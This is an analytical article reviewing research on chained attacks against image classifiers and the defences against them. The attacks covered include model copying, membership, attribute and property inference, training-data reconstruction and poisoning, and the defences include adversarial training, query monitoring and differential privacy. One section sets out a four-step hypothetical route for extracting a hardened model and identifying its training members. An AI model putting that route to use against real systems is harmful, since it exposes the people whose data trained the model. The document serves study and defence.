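The largest gain in the first table, from 50.0% to 89.4%, says little about the value of property inference. Without support, the attribute attack had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 score of 0.667. (The F1 score combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.) A classifier that answers "animal" for every image in an evenly balanced test set has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is

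2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

The unsupported attack had probably learned to give the same answer every time. Anyone could also have inferred the attribute from the target's label, with some errors, because six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and the other four are vehicles.

Support helped much less where the unsupported attack already worked. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.9% for one of the other two architectures and from 90.5% to 92.1% for the other. The 90.5% baseline is uncertain because another table in the paper gives it as 50.0%. On CelebA, where the unsupported attack always beat guessing in the main comparison, the gains were about 4 to 8 percentage points.

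It is also unclear how much of the gain required an attack on the target. The attacker uses property inference to estimate the proportion p of training images with the attribute, along with a confidence c in that estimate, and then samples their own data at the rate c × (1 − p). Liu and colleagues say they used balanced training sets for everything except property inference. If that includes this test, p was 0.5 and an attacker following the rule would have used roughly equal numbers of images with and without the attribute, which they could do without querying the target.

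The evaluation-stage pairing makes a similar adjustment to membership scores. If 80% of the training images show animals but only 50% of the non-members do, animal pictures are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as common among members as among non-members. The adjustment slightly raises the odds of membership for every animal picture by the same factor, so it doesn't help separate members from non-members among those pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the adjusted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 model found at most four of every 1,000 members.

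### Three attacks in a row, and why copying was left out

Liu and colleagues also combined three attacks, using adversarial examples to improve property inference and property inference to improve a third attack. Attribute inference on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 model rose from 89.4% with two attacks to 90.1% with three. Membership inference on Places was 63.0% accurate alone, 64.7% with two attacks and 65.2% with three. The extra attack helped so little because property inference was already more than 95% confident about the target models, so making it more accurate on average added almost no new information for the third attack.

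The study left out model stealing, which it treated as just a way to gain white-box access, because it examined how one attack can help another without changing the second attack's overall procedure. The white-box attacks used the target's own gradients, so the results don't show how well the same attacks would work for someone who had only a copy of the model.

### Predicting pairings from what an attacker knows

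The 2026 survey by Duddu and colleagues includes model copying. It describes hypothetical attackers who sell information to each other or share the cost of obtaining it. For example, an attacker searching for an adversarial example may send many queries before one succeeds, and would usually throw away the rest. A second attacker could use those queries and their answers to train a copy of the model.

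The survey identifies four kinds of knowledge that make attacks on a finished model more effective:

1. Auxiliary data: how good the attacker's data are, and how much they overlap with the training set.
2. Distribution: how closely the attacker's data match the training set in their overall make-up.
3. Function: how closely the attacker's stand-in model behaves like the target.
4. Architecture: how closely the stand-in's structure matches the target's.

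Duddu and colleagues used earlier papers to list what each attack provides and what it benefits from. They predict that one attack will help another if the first provides at least one item that the second benefits from. For example, model extraction provides the model's function and architecture, and property inference benefits from both, as well as from auxiliary data. Copying a model should therefore help an attacker infer properties of its training set.

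The survey later refines the rule to count only what the second attacker doesn't already have. A copied model doesn't help an attacker who already has the target's parameters, and reconstructed training data doesn't help one who already has the whole training set.

The table shows the survey's evidence for each pairing, with the first attack in the rows and the second in the columns. "Earlier" means the survey found published work, "tested" means Duddu and colleagues ran their own experiment, and "predicted" means only the rule supports the pairing.

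| First attack | Adversarial examples | Extraction | Membership | Attribute | Property | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | – | earlier | earlier | predicted | earlier | predicted |
| Extraction | earlier | – | earlier | earlier | tested | predicted |
| Membership | predicted | earlier | – | earlier | predicted | earlier |
| Attribute | predicted | predicted | predicted | – | predicted | predicted |
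| Property | predicted | predicted | earlier | earlier | – | predicted |
| Reconstruction | predicted | earlier | tested | tested | tested | – |

The rule is difficult to test because it predicts that one attack will strengthen the other in all 30 pairings. One would expect the four experiments to succeed if the rule is right, but also if nearly any extra knowledge helps nearly any attack a little. By the survey's own lists, the rule should also have left one pairing undecided, because attribute inference provides only knowledge of the distribution, which the survey does not list among the things that help property inference.

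The rule also doesn't predict how much an attack will gain. Four of the 12 "earlier" entries are the pairings that Liu and colleagues tested, and in one of these, property inference barely improved membership inference. That pairing gets the same "yes" as the loop in MExMI, which raised a copy's fidelity by up to 11 percentage points.

SSG's own summary, *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), says that the rule "accurately predicts new ones". The survey is more cautious. It calls the rule a heuristic based on correlations rather than causes, and says that five experiments do not establish how well it works in general.

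### Copying before property inference

To test the prediction about copying, Duddu and colleagues trained classifiers on two face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace. The attacker had to decide which of two ratios of a demographic group a training set contained, such as 45% or 55%. In the baseline, the attacker trained shadow models on their own photographs without querying the target. In the other two conditions, the attacker extracted the shadow models from the target, using either the same architecture as the target or a different one. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations.

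| Faces | Ratios to tell apart | Shadow models without queries | Copies, different architecture | Copies, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 45% or 55% | 70.0 ± 14.6% | 98.0 ± 3.3% | 99.0 ± 1.4% |
| CelebA | 47.5% or 52.5% | 55.0 ± 18.1% | 96.5 ± 4.2% | 98.5 ± 3.4% |
| UTKFace | 45% or 55% | 55.0 ± 3.1% | 91.5 ± 4.5% | 93.0 ± 7.4% |
| UTKFace | 47.5% or 52.5% | 45.5 ± 10.8% | 88.0 ± 7.8% | 92.5 ± 4.7% |

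The baselines are noisy. With five runs and a standard deviation of 14.6 points, the true average for the 70% baseline could plausibly be from about 52% to 88%, and one baseline is below the 50% expected from guessing. The copies did so much better that noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The attacker also didn't need to know the target's architecture, since using a different one lowered the score by at most 4.5 points.

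More seriously, the survey does not explain how the attacker obtained copies for both ratios. The attack needs examples of models trained at each ratio to learn the difference, but a copy of the target can reflect only the target's own ratio. If the researchers copied several models whose ratios they already knew, the attacker had information that would not be available against a single unknown model. The result supports the prediction that copies make better shadow models, but a real attacker might not reach 98% or 99% accuracy.

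### Using reconstructed records in other attacks

The other three successful experiments began with reconstruction. Duddu and colleagues recovered training images from gradients and substituted them for 25%, 50% or 75% of the attacker's own data. They then trained shadow models or attack classifiers on the mixture.

For membership inference, they used the attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01, which must mean 1% rather than 0.01%, because the test set had only 1,000 non-members. The percentages are small, so the table converts them into members found out of 1,000. At this false-positive rate, the attack also wrongly flags about ten non-members, and random guessing would find about ten members.

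| Share of attacker's data replaced | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 25 |
| 25% | 25 | 27 |
| 50% | 35 | 28 |
| 75% | 21 | 26 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing half of the data more than doubled the number of members found. The attacker's list of suspected members would then contain about 35 real members, up from 15 at the start, with about ten mistakes in both cases. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best result was three members above the baseline. Counts of around 25 typically vary by about five by chance from one set of 1,000 members to another, so a difference of three is not evidence of an improvement.

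Performance fell on both datasets when reconstructed images made up 75% of the data. The researchers suggest that the benefit levels off after a few hundred images while errors keep accumulating, because each inexact reconstruction acts like a slightly mislabelled member. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, an attacker would do best to use a limited number of good reconstructions, but choosing that number would be hard without knowing which records were members.

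Attribute inference improved more steadily. The attack tried to infer a person's sex from a CelebA model and race from a UTKFace model. Its AUC, which would be 50% for guessing, rose from 69.25% to 73.95% on CelebA and from 62.94% to 67.42% on UTKFace when reconstructed images made up 75% of the data. These are modest gains for an attacker who had reconstructed half of the target's 1,000 training records. The test excluded those records and took half of its people from the rest of the training set and half from outside it.

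For property inference, the table gives the attack's accuracy at determining whether the training set was evenly balanced between men and women or split roughly nine to one.

| Faces | Alternative to 50% | No replacement | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 10% | 62.66% | 74.06% | about 76% | about 76% |
| UTKFace | 90% | 60.31% | 72.50% | 72.81% | 75.31% |
| CelebA | 10% | 60.47% | 64.53% | 68.91% | 71.09% |
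| CelebA | 90% | 63.44% | 80.78% | 82.81% | 87.66% |

It would be simpler for an attacker with these images to count the men and women in them. If just 50 of the reconstructed faces were a random sample of the training set and clear enough to show each person's sex, counting would distinguish 50% from 90% more than 99% of the time. The experiment shows that reconstructed images improve shadow models, as the rule predicts, but the second attack probably yields less information about the ratio than the attacker already had after the first.

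All three results depend on white-box access to gradients computed on private records, which copying a finished model does not provide. Images recovered from a copy might help in the same way if they resemble the training data closely enough, but these experiments did not use recovered images.

### Poisoning a model before copying it

The fifth experiment tested the survey's only negative prediction, that poisoning would not help extraction. In poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into the training set. This changes the model itself instead of what an attacker knows about it, so the prediction depends on different factors, which according to SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) are those that affect overfitting and memorisation. The survey reports that poisoning makes many other attacks more effective, including membership inference and reconstruction. Duddu and colleagues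 expected extraction to be an exception because poisoning adds unusual examples to the training set, and earlier work suggests that copies learn rare examples poorly.

The researchers trained targets on 25,000 images, some of which contained a white square meant to trigger a chosen answer. They then trained copies on the targets' answers to other images. The table shows the results with 25,000 queries.

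| Data | Poisoned share | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.37% | 85.91% | 89.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 78.19% | 78.93% | 84.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 74.70% | 75.65% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 62.24% | 56.09% | 66.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 33.69% | 34.80% | 40.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 30.38% | 31.69% | 37.51% |

The copies' fidelity fell as predicted, but so did the targets' accuracy. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 5% of the images nearly halved the target's accuracy. A model that makes many erratic mistakes is likely to be harder to imitate, whatever causes the mistakes. In accuracy, the copies matched the poisoned targets better than the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, the copy of the clean target was about six points less accurate than its target, while copies of the poisoned targets were slightly more accurate than theirs.

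The survey's text gives the poisoning rates as 0.05% to 0.2%, a hundred times lower than in its table, and says that the researchers chose low rates to avoid seriously damaging the models. The damage the models suffered suggests that the table is right. Isolating the effect of poisoning would require comparing each poisoned target with a clean one of similar accuracy. The experiment shows that this kind of poisoning did not help an attacker copy the model more faithfully, but it does not show that rare examples were the reason.

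### Two links that the survey marks as unexplored

The two later links in the central sequence are among the 14 pairings supported only by the rule, even though Tramèr and colleagues recovered faces from a copied model in 2016 and Mopuri and colleagues used class impressions in 2018.

Duddu and colleagues' search method may explain the omissions. They searched for phrases that named both attacks and described one as increasing the other, then followed the citations in the papers they found. Tramèr and colleagues presented their work as a study of model stealing, and the survey cites it as one. Mopuri and colleagues described theirs as a way to make perturbations without data. Neither paper would be easy to find with such phrases. The survey also defines reconstruction as recovering inputs or records from the training set, which may exclude recovering only a likeness of a class.

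This difference in definition matters for longer chains. Duddu and colleagues propose judging a chain by applying their rule to each neighbouring pair of attacks, but they did not test any chain of three. For example, an attacker could copy a model, reconstruct data from the copy and use that data for property inference. Both links satisfy the rule, but the experiment supporting the second used close reconstructions of individual records, obtained from the owner's gradients. Reconstruction from a copied classifier is more likely to produce one typical image per class. For a face recognition model, a typical face for each person might still reveal how many of the people are women. A model that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling would yield only two typical faces, which would reveal almost nothing about the ratio of women to men.

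## When training against adversarial examples exposes the training data

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered inputs, is one of the most effective defences against adversarial examples, the last step of the central sequence. But a model trained this way often reveals more about which records were in its training set, and it may also be easier to copy.

### Fitting a neighbourhood instead of a point

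Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L on the n training records. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each record with the worst loss that an attacker could cause nearby:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over θ,

where each maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For images, ε is usually the most that any pixel may change. Computing the maximum exactly is too hard, so the most common version approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The training program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

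The owner wants the model to be stable around every input, but the formula covers only the neighbourhoods of training records. A large network can become stable there without becoming equally stable elsewhere. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found a wide gap on a hardened CIFAR-10 model, which correctly labelled 96.08% of altered training images but only 46.61% of altered test images. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph in the same way and guesses "member" if the model still labels it correctly. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attacker would be right

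½ + ½ × (0.9608 − 0.4661) = 74.7%

of the time. The same rule applied to unaltered photographs would be right 56.4% of the time on this model and 52.5% on an ordinary one.

The researchers also left out ten training images at a time and retrained both models. Across the 60 images they tested, the hardened model's confidence in the left-out images changed more than the ordinary model's, so each image had more influence on the hardened model.

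### Six defences compared

Song and colleagues tested six defences. Three train the model on altered images: PGD training; a distributional method, which penalises large changes instead of forbidding them; and TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and its altered version. The other three compute an upper bound on the worst loss that small changes to each training image could cause, and train the model to lower that bound. This lets the owner prove, for some inputs, that no such change will alter the model's prediction.

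The researchers ran the simple loss attack on unaltered images, on altered images and, for the provable defences, on the lowest score that the bound allows. The table shows the best result for each model. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people.

| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| PGD | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
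| Distributional | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
| TRADES | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
| Provable, duality | 64.48% | 50.58% | not tested |
| Provable, abstract interpretation | 67.05% | 50.79% | not tested |
| Provable, interval bounds | 76.05% | 52.67% | not tested |

The paper concludes that all six defences increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the provable defences brought the attack's accuracy close to that of random guessing. These models fitted their training data poorly, with accuracy on unaltered training images between 75% and 90%. When the researchers used the duality method to train a model on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, which it could fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.50% without the defence to as much as 78.50% with it.

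Training against larger changes also increased the leak. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy rose from 66.54% when the model trained against changes of up to 2 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 255) to 75.67% when the limit was 8.

### Overfitting or robustness

The leak may come from overfitting rather than robustness itself. Song and colleagues tested a penalty that made the model's outputs on altered and unaltered images more alike. On Yale Face, accuracy on altered test images rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, while the attack's accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. The model became more robust and more private, although it still leaked more than the ordinary model.

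Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can either widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss. The proof covers a linear classifier for two classes, whose features follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. With k = nμ²/2σ², the expected gaps are proportional to

- ordinary training: e^(−k);
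- adversarial training: e^(−k(1 + ε/μ)²) + e^(−k(1 − ε/μ)²) − e^(−k).

For example, let n = 4 and σ = μ, so k = 2. Ordinary training gives 0.135. Adversarial training gives 0.865 when ε = μ, but almost zero when ε = 2μ, because the last two terms cancel.

The favourable case is less useful than it looks, because a change of 2μ turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, and the model ought to change its answer. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is then the wrong term. With realistic changes on CIFAR-10, hardened models leaked less than ordinary ones when the training set had 200 to 500 images, but more when it was large. The conflict therefore appears at the training set sizes that owners are likely to use, although it is not mathematically necessary.

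These studies judged the attacks only by their average accuracy. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison using the attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It included AWP, a form of PGD training that also makes small worst-case changes to the model's weights to improve generalisation. In the table, "robust" is accuracy on altered images, "gap" is the difference between training and test accuracy in percentage points, and "found" is the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

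| Training method | CIFAR-10: robust | Gap | Found | CIFAR-100: robust | Gap | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 7.2 | 8.20% | 0.0% | 29.7 | 34.17% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 17.0 | 23.78% | 16.9% | 48.2 | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 16.2 | 17.88% | 19.7% | 49.0 | 60.23% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6 | 10.58% | 23.9% | 30.9 | 39.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 11.4 | 12.43% | 23.3% | 44.6 | 57.51% |

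Every hardened model leaked more than the ordinary one, but AWP leaked much less than plain PGD training and was more robust. On CIFAR-10, AWP leaked so little more than the ordinary model that the difference could be due to chance. On house numbers, AWP also leaked less than PGD training but was slightly less robust. Hardening lowered every model's accuracy on unaltered images, by about 10 points or more on CIFAR-10 and 16 or more on CIFAR-100.

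Li and colleagues argue that overfitting explains less of the leak than earlier studies suggested. Among CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, the correlation between gap and leak was only 0.221 with the stronger attack, compared with 0.708 with a simple one. But the five CIFAR-10 models in the table rank in the same order by gap and by leak, and on CIFAR-100 only PGD and TRADES swap places. Overfitting therefore still seems to explain much of the leak from adversarial training.

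### Recent work on reducing both risks

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a model trained on other data, greatly weaken the attack that Li and colleagues used, without reducing accuracy. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that data augmentation can make membership attacks up to 100 times less effective. Both findings concern training in general, so the gains may be smaller for hardened models, which must fit the area around each training example as well as the example itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) points out that even models that generalise well can leak information about a small portion of their training records.

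Differentially private training is the obvious remedy, because it limits each record's influence by capping its gradient and adding noise, but it works badly with adversarial training. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the altered copies of each record greatly increase the time and memory that training needs, and the owner has to account for the privacy loss from each copy. The noise can also make a model less robust, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), who present *Amulet*, a software library for measuring such side effects, note that nobody has yet evaluated them comprehensively.

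### Copying a hardened model

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. They trained an ordinary model to read house numbers, then made eight hardened versions by retraining it on a mixture of normal and altered images. The attacker sent each model unrelated ImageNet photographs, received all of its scores and trained a copy with a different architecture. The table shows the copies' fidelity.

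| Queries | Ordinary target | Hardened targets, average | Hardened targets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.50% | 62.3% | 59.73–65.83% |
| 25,000 | 72.01% | 75.6% | 72.62–78.74% |
| 50,000 | 84.84% | 86.1% | 84.62–87.37% |

The copies' accuracy rose by similar amounts. The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew, and at 50,000 one hardened target was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Across all their tests, the researchers report gains of up to 1.2 times in accuracy and fidelity with less than three-quarters of the queries. The house-number results fit the claim about queries, since interpolation suggests that an attacker would need about 38,000 queries to the ordinary target to match the best result from 25,000 queries to a hardened one.

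This evidence is weaker than the evidence on membership. The paper gives no measure of the variation between repeated runs, and two hardened targets have identical results at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a transcription error. The researchers also made the altered images once, before retraining, whereas PGD training normally makes new ones as the model changes. It is also unclear why the hardened targets were easier to copy. All nine targets were between 96.1% and 96.6% accurate, so differences in accuracy do not explain it. The hardened targets' scores may have carried more information about how they separate the classes, but the study did not test this.

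Copies of hardened models also labelled more adversarial examples correctly than copies of the ordinary model. Khaled and colleagues conclude that a thief gets the robustness along with the model. However, they describe the adversarial examples as made to fool the targets, not the copies. An attack computed on a copy's own gradients would be a harder test, and might show that the copy inherited less robustness.

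### A setting that trades one leak for another

Hardening is not the only choice that can move a leak from one place to another. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, studied Gaussian process classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with stored training records. A common measure of similarity is

K(x, x_r) = e^(−‖x − x_r‖² / 2l²),

where the lengthscale l controls how far each record's influence reaches. For a record at a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.0003 if l = 0.5 and 0.61 if l = 2. A short lengthscale therefore gives each record a strong local effect, while a long one blends many records together.

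The researchers gave the membership attacker a large advantage by revealing, for most records, whether they were in the training data. Models with short lengthscales were generally more vulnerable. When the lengthscale was long and the attacker saw only the model's average prediction, the attacker did no better than guessing, except on two malware datasets. When the model also returned its uncertainty, the attacker succeeded on the house-number data too.

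But the long lengthscale was easier to discover. An attacker can train classifiers with different lengthscales and pick the one whose outputs are closest to the target's. This gave estimates of 17.28 for a true value of 16 and 2.16 for a true value of 2. The paper puts the error at 0.006 to 0.008 of the lengthscale, but both of these estimates are 8% too high. The method worked best when the attacker had some of the training data, and it mostly failed on short lengthscales.

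An owner with medical records should usually prefer to expose the lengthscale rather than the training records, because the lengthscale is a single number and reveals nothing about any person. To copy the classifier completely, an attacker would also need the training records, which the long lengthscale helps to hide.

### How an attacker could use the leak

Suppose an owner hardens an image classifier to stop adversarial examples, and an attacker has a large pool of photographs, some of which may be in the training set. The attacker could combine these results as follows:

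1. The attacker copies the hardened model, perhaps with fewer queries than an ordinary one would need.
2. The attacker uses the copy's gradients to alter each candidate photograph. Song and colleagues used the target's own gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have.
3. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the target and flags those whose correct labels still get high scores.
4. The attacker gives the flagged photographs more weight when retraining the copy, as in MExMI.

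None of these studies tested the whole route. Step 2 may not be necessary, since the attack on the CIFAR-10 model with PGD training was 74.89% accurate with unaltered images. In a pool like MExMI's, with 50,000 members and 100,000 non-members, the detection rates Li and colleagues measured would correctly identify about 11,900 members from a model with PGD training and 4,100 from an ordinary one, with about 100 false positives each. To achieve those rates, however, the attacker would need many shadow models hardened in the same way as the target, and Li and colleagues used 127 per target.

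For the final attack, an attacker would do better to make adversarial examples from images that the membership test rejected than from the recovered records. When Song and colleagues altered images using the gradients of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the model mislabelled only 4% of the training images but 53% of the test images.

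## How layered defences hold up against chained attacks

An owner can try to break a chained attack at several points, for example by making the model harder to copy, limiting what it reveals about its training records and hardening it against adversarial examples. Multiplying the failure rates of these layers gives a valid estimate of the overall risk only if breaching one layer doesn't help the attacker breach the next. Chained attacks don't meet this condition, because they are designed to use one breach to make the next easier.

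In this example, which uses invented figures, each layer fails 10% of the time when an evaluator tests it alone. But an attacker who has a copy of the model gets past the second layer half the time, and one who also has reconstructed images gets past the third 80% of the time.

| Layer | Failure rate, tested alone | Failure rate after earlier breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents copying | 10% | 10% |
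| Prevents reconstruction | 10% | 50% |
| Resists adversarial examples | 10% | 80% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 4% |

If A, B and C stand for the failures of the three layers, the chance that all of them fail is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The attack is therefore 40 times as likely to succeed as the separate tests suggest. Stand-alone tests can also overstate improvements. If the owner halves the third layer's failure rate in such a test, the overall risk stays at 4% unless the 80% figure also falls. Similarly, the hardened digit model that Papernot and colleagues tested in 2016 resisted attacks that used its own gradients much better than attacks made using a copy.

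In its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes model extraction as often a step towards other attacks, because knowing a model's architecture and weights makes stronger methods possible. Preventing extraction can therefore reduce the attacks that depend on it. But some attackers don't need extraction. They may steal the model file, build a substitute model from public data or, if they want to recover only one person's face, find that attacking the original model directly takes less effort.

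### Returning less output

A model is harder to copy when the service returns only labels instead of scores. For the face recognition model that Tramèr and colleagues copied, using only labels would have taken roughly a thousand times more effort. But later attacks have made labels more useful to attackers, and MExMI still worked well when the target returned only its highest score. In their 2026 survey, Duddu and colleagues treat labels as the minimum output needed for every attack they cover on a finished model, and note that scores make those attacks more effective. Returning less output therefore makes these attacks harder but does not rule any of them out.

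Some services return an explanation along with their scores, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the answer, often computed from the model's gradients. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these explanations help attackers.

Without an explanation, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient of a score f at an input x by choosing B random directions u_b and taking a small step δ forwards and backwards along each:

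(1 / 2δB) Σ [f(x + δu_b) − f(x − δu_b)] u_b.

When an attacker estimates the gradient from B random directions, the total variance of the estimate is (n + 1)/B times the squared length of the true gradient, where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so the attacker needs 3,073 directions, at two queries each, to bring the typical error down to the length of the gradient itself. That is 6,146 queries. An explanation that closely matches the gradient gives the attacker the gradient's direction in a single answer. Quan and colleagues mixed the explanation with random directions and reached the same success rate with about a tenth of the queries.

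They also tried a short chained attack, in which they trained a copy to match both the target's labels and its explanations, then used the copy to guide the search for adversarial examples. Explanations also greatly reduced the number of queries needed for extraction and made membership inference more effective.

Explanations can also contain training data. The survey *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) describes explanations that consist of the training records that most influenced an answer. An attacker who receives these records does not need a reconstruction attack. Owners have good reasons to offer explanations, such as meeting legal requirements and detecting discrimination, but they could give the most revealing kinds only to auditors.

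### Limiting and monitoring queries

Query limits mainly affect extraction. In the 2026 survey's list of minimum requirements, extraction is the only attack on a finished model that needs several queries, while the others can in principle work with one. A limit that would stop an attack needing millions of queries may still allow one that needs far fewer, such as Li and colleagues' face attack, which copied its target with 2,500.

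Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. At 10,000 queries per account, copying the 2016 face model would take five accounts. The fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic later estimated that new measures had greatly reduced such collection, which suggests a determined provider can still make copying much harder.

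Another approach looks for patterns in the queries. PRADA, proposed by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues in 2018, measures how far each new query is from the client's earlier queries with the same label. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who creates each query by taking a fixed step from an earlier one, as Papernot and colleagues did, produces an unnatural cluster of distances. In the researchers' tests, PRADA detected all the extraction attacks known at the time, with no false alarms.

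Later attacks avoided this pattern by sending natural photographs instead of altered copies of earlier queries. In 2019, Atli and other researchers, several of whom had worked on PRADA, found that a realistic attacker could copy complex models and evade the known defences. NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detectors.

Even a detector that works may detect an attack too late. An alarm after 40,000 queries would have done little to protect the face model, because the attacker would already have had nearly all the answers needed. The attacker would then have done the rest of the work on their own computer until they sent the adversarial examples.

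### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the trained model. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A small ε means the record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term δ allows a small excess beyond that limit, and owners normally make it tiny.

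A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a person's record and D′ lack it, and let O be all the models for which the attacker would guess "member". The probability of O is then the attack's true-positive rate under D and its false-positive rate under D′, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members. Applying the definition to guesses of "non-member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table uses the lower limit.

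| ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Real attacks usually do worse than these limits allow. Carlini and colleagues' attack found 8.4% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, whereas with ε = 3 no attack could find more than about 2% at that rate.

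The guarantee also covers copies of the model, because of a property called post-processing. Suppose an attacker uses a procedure T to copy the trained model, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. For any set S of possible copies, let O be the set of trained models that T would turn into a copy in S. The copy is in S exactly when the trained model is in O, so the definition's limit on how much one record can change the probability of O also applies to S. If T has random steps, the argument holds for each result of those steps.

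T can also be a whole chained attack, in which the attacker copies the model, reconstructs images from the copy and then runs membership inference. In the invented example, earlier breaches raised the failure rates of later layers to 50% and 80%. But differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work, and information taken from the model cannot raise that limit, however many steps the attacker takes.

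The ceiling covers only what attackers learn from that model, so it gives no protection if they steal the training files or already have the record. If the owner trains several models on the same data, the values of ε add up, so three models with ε = 1 each give a combined guarantee of ε = 3.

### What differential privacy does not stop

Differential privacy protects training records, but it does not prevent anyone from copying the model. The survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan lists its effect on extraction as unexplored. It also does not prevent adversarial examples, and may make them easier to find, because noisy training tends to leave records closer to the boundaries between classes. Differential privacy can also mask the model's gradients, but an attacker with a copy might get around this, as Papernot and colleagues did with a different defence. However, the survey cites one study in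 which suitable training settings gave both privacy and robustness.

The usual guarantee is also much weaker for facts that many records share. If one person contributes k records, the guarantee for that person is roughly kε. Duplicates and closely related records weaken it in the same way. The 2016 face model used seven photographs of each person, so training it with ε = 1 per photograph would give ε = 7 per person, which is almost no protection at a false-positive rate of 1%. The owner could treat all of a person's photographs as one record, but then the model could hardly learn to recognise anyone, because removing a person's photographs must barely change it.

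Differential privacy protects single records, so it guarantees little protection against property inference, which concerns the whole training set. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that differentially private training weakened one such attack, but that attackers who knew the training settings could adapt.

### Tests against combined attacks

In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Yugeng Liu and colleagues tested differentially private models against their paired attacks. They set ε to 10, 20 and 50, values at which the privacy guarantee would still be met if an attacker identified nearly every member of the training data. The tests therefore show how the added noise affects the attacks in practice, but not whether a strong guarantee would protect a model against them.

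Even this weak protection reduced accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 67.7% to between 32.7% and 45.6%. On the photographs of places, accuracy fell to between 23.3% and 29.5%, compared with about 67% for the unprotected models of other architectures.

In one CIFAR-10 test of a model protected by differential privacy, membership inference was 52.9% accurate alone and 65.9% accurate when it also used distances to adversarial examples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined attack identified four in every 1,000 members, up from one. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can partly bypass differential privacy by combining attacks. A simpler reading is that the privacy parameter ε was too large to provide a useful limit.

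The improvement may not come from memorisation. When the animals and vehicles were balanced, the protected CIFAR-10 models were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate on their training images than on new ones, whereas a model normally does at least as well on images it has seen. If the experiment altered the training images, for example by cropping them at random, an attack might have been detecting those alterations.

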